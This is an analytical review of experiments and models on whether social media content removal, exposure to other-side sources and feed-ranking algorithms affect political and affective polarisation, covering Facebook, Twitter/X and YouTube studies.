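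Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, researchers at Meta, studied six occasions when Facebook removed known members of organisations it had banned for promoting hate. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), they compared the organisations' audiences with similar users before and after the removals. On average, the audiences went on to view and produce less hateful content. The people closest to the leadership showed signs of a backlash at first, but over time they too engaged less with hateful content. The findings support the idea that removing the source of harmful content works, at least for organised groups whose followers depend on a few leaders. However, the audience was small and unusual, and Thomas and Wahedi measured hateful content, not feelings about political parties.

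The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared tweets by Trump's followers with those of a representative sample of US Twitter users, before and after his account was deleted. The toxicity of the followers' tweets fell by around 25% relative to the comparison group, an effect close in size to the one in the browser experiment. The effect was larger for Republicans and for tweets supporting Trump. People who did not follow Trump but followed somebody who did also changed, which is consistent with hostility passing from person to person.

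But the followers also tweeted less, so part of the fall may have come from the angriest of them going quiet or leaving. Twitter also deleted Trump's account two days after the attack on the US Capitol, and according to Tech Policy Press, platforms removed tens of thousands of other accounts in the same period. A study in *Nature* found that these removals reduced misinformation on Twitter, so it is difficult to separate their effect from that of deleting Trump's account. Müller and Schwarz also measured how Trump's followers wrote, not how they felt about Democrats. Followers who thought the deletion unfair could have become more polite on Twitter while growing more resentful of the other side.

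Removal seems to reduce a person's overall reach, even when they move to another platform. A study of 101 removed influencers, also covered by Tech Policy Press, found that online attention to them fell, including attention to Trump. But ordinary users may move too. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (2025) raises this concern, and Rizzi and Stalinski likewise warn that regulation pushes users towards less regulated spaces. If the most partisan users leave for a site where nearly everybody agrees with them, the original platform becomes calmer but exposure becomes more segregated. Evaluating only the original platform would make removal look successful.

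### Removing every political advertisement

Researchers have rarely removed a whole category of content and also measured polarisation. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues did both for political advertisements in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), one of several experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 presidential election. From a sample of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, they randomly chose a subset and removed political advertisements from their feeds for the six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge, turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate.

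This experiment was much larger than the browser studies and measured the right outcome, but its bearing on the two explanations is less clear. Nobody had classed the advertisements as harmful, and the most common kind asked for money. Campaigns also aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters, so Democrats and Republicans saw different ones. Removing the advertisements took away both a category of content and a small amount of segregated exposure, with no visible effect.

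The null result is evidence against the view that political advertising on these platforms was a major cause of polarisation in those weeks. We can infer little from it about abuse from other users, which remained in the feed. Participants also still saw campaign messages on television and in ordinary posts, and people who have lived through years of party conflict may not change much in six weeks.

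### Is there enough harmful content to matter?

Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe who look for it. If so, removing such content can do little to change a country's average level of polarisation.

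Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of adults see nearly all the harmful content, and that removing it would shrink each one's thermometer gap by 10 degrees, a very large effect. The national average gap would fall by half a degree, slightly less than one year of the US trend. Americans' warmth towards the other party fell by about 27 degrees between 1978 and 2024. If 5% of adults accounted for that whole decline, each of them would have had to cool by nearly 550 degrees, which is impossible on a 100-degree scale.

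A supporter of removal could reasonably reply that the answer depends on what counts as harmful. Budak and colleagues write about false and inflammatory content. The browser experiment used a looser definition, under which about one item in fifteen was toxic, which is not rare. Its participants were heavy users recruited largely on Twitter, so the figure for users in general may be lower. But a looser definition also includes more ordinary rudeness, which is less likely to concern the parties.

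The other reply is that the fringe affects everybody else. Its members write posts, journalists quote them, and their hostility spreads to followers of followers, as in the Trump study. But a multiplier of the size estimated above would only turn a 30% cut into a 41% cut, which is far too small to close the gap between a 5% fringe and a nationwide trend. The fringe might have a stronger indirect effect through politicians or the news, but none of these removal studies measured it.

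Budak and colleagues still want platforms to be accountable for harmful content at the extremes, where consumption is heaviest and the danger of real-world harm is greatest. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a discouraging result on mental health, but they point to strong evidence that reducing hateful content can curb hate crimes. Removing such content could be well worth doing for that reason, even if it does almost nothing to reduce polarisation.

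### What removal does to the posts that remain

When a platform takes posts down, the remaining posts get more readers. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) model the consequences, assuming that people who write posts care how readers respond. Users in the model belong to a larger political group or a smaller one, and each may write one post. Readers dislike toxic posts, and they also dislike civil posts from the other side. The platform removes toxic posts regardless of their politics.

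A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Out of every 100 readers, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B. A civil post gains a point for each reader on the author's side and loses a point for each reader on the other side, so an A author scores 70 − 30 = +40 and a B author scores −40. B authors write only if they enjoy it enough to outweigh the hostility. If the platform removes the 6.6% of posts that are toxic, each remaining post reaches about 107 readers instead of 100. The A author's score rises to about +43 and the B author's falls to about −43. A B author who gets 42 points of enjoyment from writing would therefore post before the removal but not after it. The higher score for A authors also leads some who were reluctant to start posting.

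The supply of posts has shifted towards the majority, although the rule was neutral and the people who stopped posting had been polite. Majority readers therefore see more posts they agree with, and minority readers see fewer. This happens only if the groups are unequal and readers strongly dislike the other side. If the groups were equal, both authors would score zero before and after removal. If readers ignored the other side's posts, the B author's score would rise from +30 to +32, and removal would encourage everybody.

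The size of the effect depends on how much harmful content there is to remove. In the example, only B authors whose enjoyment is worth between 40 and 43 points fall silent. That range would be wider on a platform full of abuse. The model also assumes that the groups already dislike each other, so it describes how removal might change who speaks on a polarised platform, not how the platform became polarised.

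Bao and Liu offer little evidence that this happens. They point out that after Reddit banned a number of toxic communities in 2020, some toxic users became more active, but most users posted less or stopped, especially the less toxic ones. That fits the general idea that removal discourages people who did nothing wrong, but it doesn't show that a political minority withdrew more than the majority, which is the distinctive prediction. Testing that prediction would require tracking authors' politics before and after a platform changes its rules. The browser experiments can't do this, because hiding a post in a few hundred browsers doesn't change any author's audience enough for them to notice. Removal across a whole platform might therefore work better than those experiments suggest if the multiplier is real, or worse if minority authors withdraw.

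Bao and Liu examine an obvious remedy for this side effect of removal: showing each post mainly to readers on the author's own side. This personalisation protects minority authors from hostile readers, but it narrows their reach and can revive toxic posting within each group. The remedy would also push the platform towards segregated exposure.

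## Experiments that changed the political mix of people's sources

To test the effect of segregated exposure, researchers have to change how much people see from each political side while leaving every post on the platform, rather than hide toxic posts. Four teams have done this, on Facebook, Twitter and a replica of YouTube. They selected material by the politics of its source or argument, not by whether it was harmful, so their experiments mainly test the distribution explanation.

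### What Facebook users saw in 2020

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how politically segregated feeds were. They worked with Meta, which gave them data on every US adult who used Facebook at least once a month. Meta's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. Sources scoring 0.4 or less counted as liberal, those scoring 0.6 or more as conservative, and the rest as neither.

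Between late June and late September 2020, the median Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. While 20.6% of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources, 23.1% got a quarter or less. People who used Facebook every day had a similar mix to everyone else. So a large minority of users were in a filter bubble, and most of the others had feeds that favoured like-minded sources but also included a substantial share from elsewhere.

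Most of the material from like-minded sources had nothing to do with politics. It could be holiday photographs posted by a cousin with the same politics. Posts about politics made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. At the control group's average of 267 posts a day, that is roughly 18 political posts, ten of them from like-minded sources.

### Cutting like-minded posts by a third

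Nyhan and colleagues then ran an experiment on 23,377 users who had agreed to take part but did not know which group they were in. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook demoted all content, political or not, from like-minded friends, pages and groups in the treated users' feeds. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed. Like-minded sources accounted for 36.2% of views in the treated group and 53.7% in the control group.

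Neutral sources filled most of the gap left by like-minded ones. Their share rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, while the cross-cutting share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Each day, the average treated user saw 51 fewer like-minded posts, about 23 more neutral ones and about 16 more cross-cutting ones. Facebook feeds drew mainly on accounts people already followed, and few of those were cross-cutting. If political posts were as small a share of those 16 posts as of the rest of the feed, the treatment added about one cross-cutting political post a day.

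The change in sources also reduced the share of posts that Facebook's software classed as uncivil, from 3.15% to 2.81%, and the share from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, from 0.76% to 0.55%. If partisan dislike had also fallen, these changes in content could have been part of the reason.

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants after the election, while the treatment was still running, and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD towards more partisan consistency, but was not statistically significant. The researchers ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. None of the 272 subgroup estimates,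 including those for strong ideologues and people with especially like-minded feeds, was significant.

Behaviour changed more than attitudes. Treated users saw fewer like-minded posts, so they clicked on, liked and shared fewer in total, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw and less likely to engage with each cross-cutting post. A ranking algorithm that predicts engagement would learn from this to show more like-minded posts again, so a platform would have to keep overriding the algorithm's predictions to maintain the new mix.

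Meta's involvement is a reason for suspicion, but the academics took no money from the company, had the final say over the analysis and registered their plan before seeing the data. Meta could not block publication. The *Author Correction* (2023) deleted one row of a supplementary table that had wrongly described a count of rule violations as "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior", but the main results did not change. A more serious complication is that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the control group's feed was not quite the usual one.

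### Paying people to follow the other side

Nyhan and colleagues mostly removed like-minded posts, whereas Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, added opposing ones in much larger numbers. In October 2017 a survey firm recruited 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account (a bot) for a month. They told these participants that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about.

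Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. Each bot drew on a list of 4,176 political accounts of elected officials, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets, including one about an animal picture that the bot posted and then deleted.

The researchers measured opinions before and after with ten policy questions, combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative than those who did not. Democrats who received it ended 0.02 points more liberal, well within the range of chance.

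Bail and colleagues also report much larger effects for Republicans who paid closer attention, up to 0.60 points for those who answered every question correctly. These larger effects mostly result from how they were calculated, and are not good evidence that more exposure produces more backlash. The method assumes that the offer affected only people who met a given standard of attention, so it attributes the whole group's movement to them. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who received the offer answered every question correctly, and dividing the whole group's effect of 0.12 points by 53/316 gives about 0.7, close to the reported figure. The statistical significance hardly changes from one standard to the next, because all the estimates rest on the same underlying difference. The whole-group estimate of 0.12 is more reliable.

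Bail and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the experiment. They could not identify why Republicans moved. Perhaps participants reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the politicians and activists on the list, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. People who aren't paid might ignore such messages. The scale measures opinions on policy, not dislike of Democrats, so the result concerns issue polarisation.

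Most models of harmless information also do not allow for a backlash. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, even a very biased reader who sees more support for the other side ends up closer to it than they would have otherwise. A backlash requires repulsion, where contact with an opposing view moves someone further from it. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) includes repulsion and offers it as a possible explanation of the Republican result, but its model is not fitted to any data and, according to the paper, researchers dispute whether repulsion happens.

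### Offering people the other side's news

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports the most encouraging result for advocates of rebalancing people's sources. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements. At the end of a survey, a random third saw buttons to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Another third saw buttons for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the remaining third saw none.

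Levy neither required nor paid anyone to subscribe, but 48% of those offered opposing outlets subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered like-minded ones. Facebook then treated the outlets like any others the user followed. People offered opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites 79% more often over the next two weeks, though from a low base of 1.7 visits.

About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Levy measured affective polarisation with an index of five items, including feeling thermometers and a question about how upset people would be if their child married a supporter of the other party. The index was 0.03 SD lower among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered like-minded ones, and Levy estimated a difference of 0.06 SD for those who subscribed. The gap between thermometer ratings of the two parties fell by 0.58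 degrees for everyone who received the offer, which is about one year of the US trend, and by 0.96 degrees for subscribers.

These effects are small, and the thermometer result on its own is only marginally significant. The comparison with people who received no offer is less reliable, because more of those people completed the second survey. In that comparison, most of the effect appears to come from the opposing outlets, while the like-minded ones changed little.

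Political opinions did not change (the estimated effect was 0.005 SD), and Levy found no sign that opposing outlets pushed either liberals or conservatives further from those outlets' views. Of the five items in the polarisation index, the one that changed most was whether people found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants learned some of the arguments behind positions they still rejected, and so thought better of the people who held them. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly.

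### The algorithm's share in Levy's experiment

Levy's experiment also caught the ranking algorithm contributing to segregated exposure. In the first two weeks, people offered like-minded outlets saw 64 additional posts from them, and people offered opposing outlets saw only 31. (These counts come from a browser extension that a subset of participants installed, so they leave out phones.) To explain the difference, Levy broke exposure into three parts:

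posts seen = outlets subscribed to × share of the feed that each subscription produces × total posts viewed

Levy then estimated how much of the shortfall would disappear if each part in turn were as large for opposing outlets as for like-minded ones. All three parts contributed, and the largest contribution was from the one that reflects the algorithm. After a user subscribed to an opposing outlet, Facebook showed them fewer of its posts than it would have shown from a like-minded one. People also subscribed to fewer opposing outlets and, less certainly, used Facebook a little less after subscribing to them.

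Facebook could have produced this pattern without ranking posts by their politics, because an algorithm that predicts clicks would do the same if people had clicked less on that sort of outlet in the past. Changing the algorithm alone might achieve little, since a fairer ranking can't show people outlets they don't follow.

Levy also estimated that the thermometer gap would be 3.94 degrees smaller, or about seven years of the US trend, if the news in people's Facebook feeds were evenly split between the two sides. That assumes that the outlets affected attitudes only through the mix of news in the feed and that everybody would respond like the people who accepted the offer. Few people get such an even mix anywhere. If Facebook's mix instead matched the one that the same people found on news sites they reached by other routes, the gap would shrink by between 0.24 and 0.62 degrees, or about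 a year of the trend or less. The second estimate is the better guide to how much extra polarisation came from Facebook.

### Rearranging YouTube's recommendations

Facebook and Twitter users mostly see accounts they have chosen, whereas much of YouTube's influence is thought to come from its recommendations. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, they manipulated over 130,000 recommendations.

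In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and one took the other side. For the rest, two took each side. People with firm views always started with a video that agreed with them, while moderates started with one from either side.

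Conservatives given lopsided recommendations chose a 12-point smaller share of liberal videos than conservatives given balanced ones, and liberals given lopsided recommendations chose a 6-point larger share. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points in both groups. So the change in viewing came largely from which videos were recommended, although participants in every group also favoured videos from their own side.

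Attitudes hardly changed. Only two comparisons between lopsided and balanced recommendations showed a significant shift in policy opinions, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 points to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. Affective polarisation did not change consistently.

The fourth experiment tested whether increasingly extreme videos would radicalise people, an idea often called the rabbit hole. Participants could not choose their videos. Some saw a sequence on the minimum wage that grew more extreme, while others saw one that stayed constant. The escalation made no difference, but the side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates' opinions.

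The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of years of watching. Liu and colleagues reply that this was long by the standards of their field. In their review of a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and some very short videos had shifted opinions. This is a fair defence for opinions about a particular policy, but less so for dislike of a party, which probably changes more slowly. The recommendations also did not adapt to each person's viewing history, whereas YouTube's can.

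Liu and colleagues cite a second, longer YouTube experiment, in which Haroon and colleagues nudged more than 2,000 frequent users towards balanced news. The users' viewing became more balanced, but their attitudes did not change detectably.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to what people saw | Length | Affective polarisation | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded share of the feed cut from 54% to 36% | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
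| Bail and colleagues | 24 retweets a day from the other side | 1 month | Not reported | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative |
| Levy | Offer of opposing instead of like-minded news outlets | 2 months | Down 0.03 SD | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | Three of four recommended videos on one side, instead of two | 23 minutes | No consistent change | Two small shifts to the right |

Differences in what they measured explain only part of the disagreement between Bail and colleagues and Levy. Their main results could both be true, because a person can become more conservative on policy and also feel warmer towards Democrats. But Levy also measured opinions, in a much larger sample, and found no backlash among conservatives, so the conflict over issue polarisation needs another explanation.

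The amount of exposure is a plausible explanation for why the two experiments' results differed. Bail's bot sent out about 720 retweets in a month, while Levy's participants saw 31 additional posts from opposing outlets in two weeks, about two a day. Bail and colleagues also asked participants to switch off Twitter's ranking algorithm so that the tweets would appear. A little of the other side's news might inform people and a lot might irritate them, but no experiment has varied only the amount.

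The two experiments also used different kinds of messages. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy used news outlets instead of opinion leaders. Levy makes the same point and suggests that people are more likely to get upset at an opposing politician than at an opposing newspaper. This seems plausible, although the bots also retweeted media organisations, and Fox News and MSNBC are not neutral.

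Levy also suggests that the two studies differ in who consented to take part. A conservative who cannot stand MSNBC would decline a free subscription but might follow a liberal bot for $11 and an additional $18. Bail's results therefore include people who would see the other side only if paid, whereas Levy's describe people who were willing to see it without payment.

A platform that rebalanced everyone's feed would not be asking for volunteers, so the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is the most relevant of the four to platforms. It demoted like-minded posts, which raised the cross-cutting share of people's feeds without asking them to follow anyone new, and it produced neither warmer feelings toward the other side nor a backlash. But its treatment was also the least concentrated, since neutral posts filled most of the gap and few posts of any kind were political, so it could easily have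 missed an effect as small as Levy's.

The length of the experiments explains little of why their effects went in different directions. The backlash appeared after one month and the warming after two, while no effect appeared after three. Timing may matter more, since Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment during a presidential election, when most people had firm opinions and heard about politics from many other sources.

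### What three months can detect

Together, these experiments are strong evidence against one version of the distribution explanation, that the political mix of a feed keeps users hostile from month to month. If dislike depended on a steady supply of like-minded posts, cutting them by a third for three months should have reduced it somewhat.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about the possibility that each year of segregated exposure adds a little lasting dislike. At the pace of the US trend, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties grows by only about 0.14 degrees in three months. On the very generous assumption that like-minded feeds caused all of this growth and the experiment stopped it completely, the treated and control groups would have ended 0.14 degrees apart, or about 0.005 SD using the 1978 spread. Nyhan and colleagues put the smallest effect on affective polarisation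 that they could detect at 0.019 SD, more than three times as large, so their experiment would have returned a null result even in this case.

Andy Guess, a Princeton political scientist who worked on the study, acknowledged this gap in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. He said three months was longer than any experiment he had previously worked on, but some people had been using Facebook for more than a decade. The team found no difference in the effect between newer and older users. This comparison is little help, because if accumulated dislike persists, neither group would lose any of it when their feeds changed.

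Guess also noted that Facebook supplies only a fraction of the information people get, and that studies of television have tended to find somewhat larger effects. Even a large change in someone's feed may therefore only slightly change what they hear about politics. This helps explain the null result, but it also weakens the case for blaming the feed for polarisation.

Increasing people's exposure to like-minded sources might also do more harm than reducing it does good. Nyhan and colleagues only reduced it, partly for ethical reasons. Levy, as well as Liu and colleagues, gave some people more content from their own side and found little change, which is somewhat reassuring. But Levy's like-minded outlets added only a few posts a day to feeds that already leaned that way, and Liu's videos lasted less than half an hour. Neither resembles a switch from mixed sources to only like-minded ones.

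All four experiments also changed what scattered individuals saw while their friends, politicians and news outlets carried on as before. If a whole town's feeds changed, people would discuss different things with each other, and campaigners might no longer benefit from attacking the other party. Törnberg's model describes this kind of collective change, in which everyone's choice of whom to copy shifts at once. Randomly treating one user in thousands cannot reproduce it. Randomising whole communities could get closer, but none of the four experiments did this.

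## Experiments that switched ranking algorithms on or off

Some researchers have replaced the whole ranking algorithm instead of adjusting one feature of it. Their experiments test the distribution explanation in its broadest form, because ranking affects how much politics users see, who wrote it and how hostile it is. But all of these change at once, so the experiments can't show which change caused any fall in partisan dislike. If dislike stayed the same, two changes might have cancelled each other out.

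### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known of these experiments came from the same partnership with Meta as Nyhan and colleagues' study of like-minded sources. Over the same three months in late 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to an announcement from Guess's school, Princeton SPIA (*Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

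People spent about a fifth less time on the platforms when their feeds were chronological instead of ranked. Participants were already heavy users, and the control group spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user, while the chronological group spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological group's feeds also changed in several ways, shown in the table. The chronological figures in the first three rows are calculated from the percentage changes the Center published, and the last two rows come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

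| Share of the average Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts, including those with slurs | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Posts from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Facebook's algorithm showed users a larger share of uncivil posts and a smaller share of untrustworthy ones than a chronological feed did. It also showed them more from both political sides and less from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences, which does not fit a simple filter bubble. On Instagram, switching to a chronological feed raised the political and untrustworthy shares by less than on Facebook, and did not lower the uncivil share.

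On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed reduced two suspected causes of polarisation, incivility and like-minded sources. The switch did not significantly change affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge on either platform. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD, a little under one degree on the 1978 thermometer scale, or a year and a half of the US trend. But untrustworthy posts increased as incivility fell, so the null result does not show that either incivility or untrustworthy posts are harmless. It does suggest that regulators would not reduce partisan dislike much in the short term by requiring a chronological feed.

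*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a companion study led by the same researchers, kept the ranking algorithm but hid all reshared posts from some Facebook users for three months. This tests resharing, one part of distribution, because the researchers chose which posts to hide by how they had reached the user, not by their content.

Hiding reshares cut political news in the feed by more than half and posts from untrustworthy sources by 31%. The share of like-minded content fell only slightly, from 53.7% to 51.1%. Affective and issue polarisation did not change significantly. Participants knew less about the news, although the researchers were unsure how far that would apply to users in general. Guess told Princeton SPIA that news knowledge fell because reshares carry some misinformation but even more news from trustworthy sources.

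### Facebook's emergency changes

The ranked feed used for comparison was itself changing during these experiments. Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the protection came partly from emergency measures.

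To estimate how much the changes mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset of news links and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed's share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's. The gap would have been about 22%, roughly half the reported figure.

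This estimate is only rough. The drop began nearly six weeks into the experiment, which suggests that it subtracts too much from the gap. But false claims may have surged after the election, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the 24% figure implies. The two teams also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from an account with two or more reports against it.

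More importantly for polarisation, some of the changes targeted hostility. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, using a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol. One measure demoted posts in proportion to how likely Facebook's software rated them to be hate speech or incitement to violence. Facebook withdrew such demotions in early December, while the experiment was still running, and brought them back after the attack in January.

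So for part of its run, the study compared a chronological feed with one that Facebook was ranking more cautiously than usual. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm makes people more hostile, this comparison would have understated its effect. How much is unclear, because the dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

Guess and colleagues replied that they stood by their process and results and had presented their findings more cautiously than Meta had. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. The journal's editor said that no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposted a newspaper report. Critics of industry partnerships objected in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the project's original papers had explicitly mentioned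 the changes.

The critics are right about disclosure, because a general warning about other ranking systems does not tell readers that the system changed halfway through. But their objection mostly concerns what the feeds contained. It suggests that the comparison might have come out differently in an ordinary autumn, but it gives no reason to think that the chronological feed reduced dislike and the surveys missed it.

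### Switching X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues took the ranked feed away from some people who already had one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched the algorithm on for people who had been using a chronological feed. They could do this because in 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, the "For you" tab, and a chronological one, the "Following" tab. About a quarter of the American users in the study had been using the chronological feed.

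The researchers recruited people through the polling company YouGov and did not need X's cooperation. Participants answered a survey in July, were randomly assigned to one of the two feeds, and got $2.50 for staying on it and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second, and 85% of those said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

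| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people who started on the chronological feed) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people who started on the ranked feed) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up 0.14 SD | Down 0.06 SD, not significant |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | Up 0.11 SD | No significant change |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | Up 0.08 SD | No significant change |
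| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | Up 0.12 SD | No significant change |
| All policy and news opinions combined, in a conservative direction | Up 0.12 SD | No significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the ranked feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president.

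Of the two explanations, this is evidence about amplification. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for everyone else, so it was not simply showing each side its own views. The code need not favour conservatives to produce this result. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted posts that drew engagement, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. In another setting, the same kind of ranking might favour the left.

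The null result on affective polarisation is quite precise. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on was −0.004 SD, and the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.018 SD, so an effect larger than about 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. The measure combines affective polarisation with party identification, which tends to change slowly. Seven weeks, like the three months on Facebook, is also too short to detect a slow build-up of dislike.

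Issue polarisation may have increased, though Gauthier and colleagues did not measure it directly. When they split the sample by party, Republicans and independents accounted for the change in opinions, while Democrats hardly moved. If Republicans move right and Democrats stay where they are, their positions grow further apart, even if neither side likes the other any less. But the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, so this possibility still needs testing.

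### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Switching the ranking algorithm off did not move opinions back, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect equal and opposite to that of switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm shows users posts by strangers, and some users start following these strangers, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too.

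An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Someone follows 20 accounts that post equally often, two of them conservative, so 10% of the posts in their chronological feed are conservative. The ranked feed raises that to 20%, and while using it they follow two more conservative accounts. If the algorithm is then switched off, four of the 22 accounts in the chronological feed are conservative, or 18%. A researcher who observed only the switch-off would see a fall from 20% to 18% and might decide that the algorithm hardly mattered, although turning it on had doubled the conservative share.

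Gauthier and colleagues checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds that the switched participants would have seen at the end also contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

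This supports the explanation, but nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that its effects persist by comparing people new to the ranked feed with people who had long used it. Following the newcomers after they returned to a chronological feed would test this directly.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated, and used X more for news. Weighting the two groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry. But people who make an effort to avoid an algorithm may differ in ways a survey doesn't record, such as wanting control.

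The number of new followers also seems too small to explain the average shift in opinion of 0.12 SD. An extra 3.7% of people followed a conservative account. If they alone accounted for the shift, they would have had to move by more than 3 SD each, which is not credible. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, but most of the shift probably came from seeing posts in the ranked feed. If so, the lack of any reversal suggests that the new opinions lasted without much reinforcement.

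Whichever explanation is right, experiments that only switch an algorithm off are weaker evidence than they look. The Facebook users in the 2020 study already had ranked feeds when it began, and those switched to chronological feeds still saw posts from the friends, pages and groups they had chosen earlier. If ranking had influenced those choices or formed lasting opinions, both groups were affected, and comparing them could not reveal the effect. According to Iyer's summary, Guess and colleagues also noted that friends of the chronological users still had ranked feeds, which may have influenced what those friends shared.

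This argument is limited because it relies on an experiment on a different platform three years later, and Gauthier and colleagues call for more evidence on what happens when other platforms switch an algorithm on. It also supports the distribution explanation more for opinions than for dislike, since affective polarisation did not change in their experiment even when the algorithm was new to people.

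As with the political mix of feeds, switching off ranking may matter only when a platform does it for everybody. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated such a switch in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model fitted to Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. The model estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, then how likely the user is to retweet them. When everybody had a chronological feed, the audiences of different groups of politicians and outlets overlapped more in every month studied. Users also spread their attention over more accounts and retweeted modestly less.

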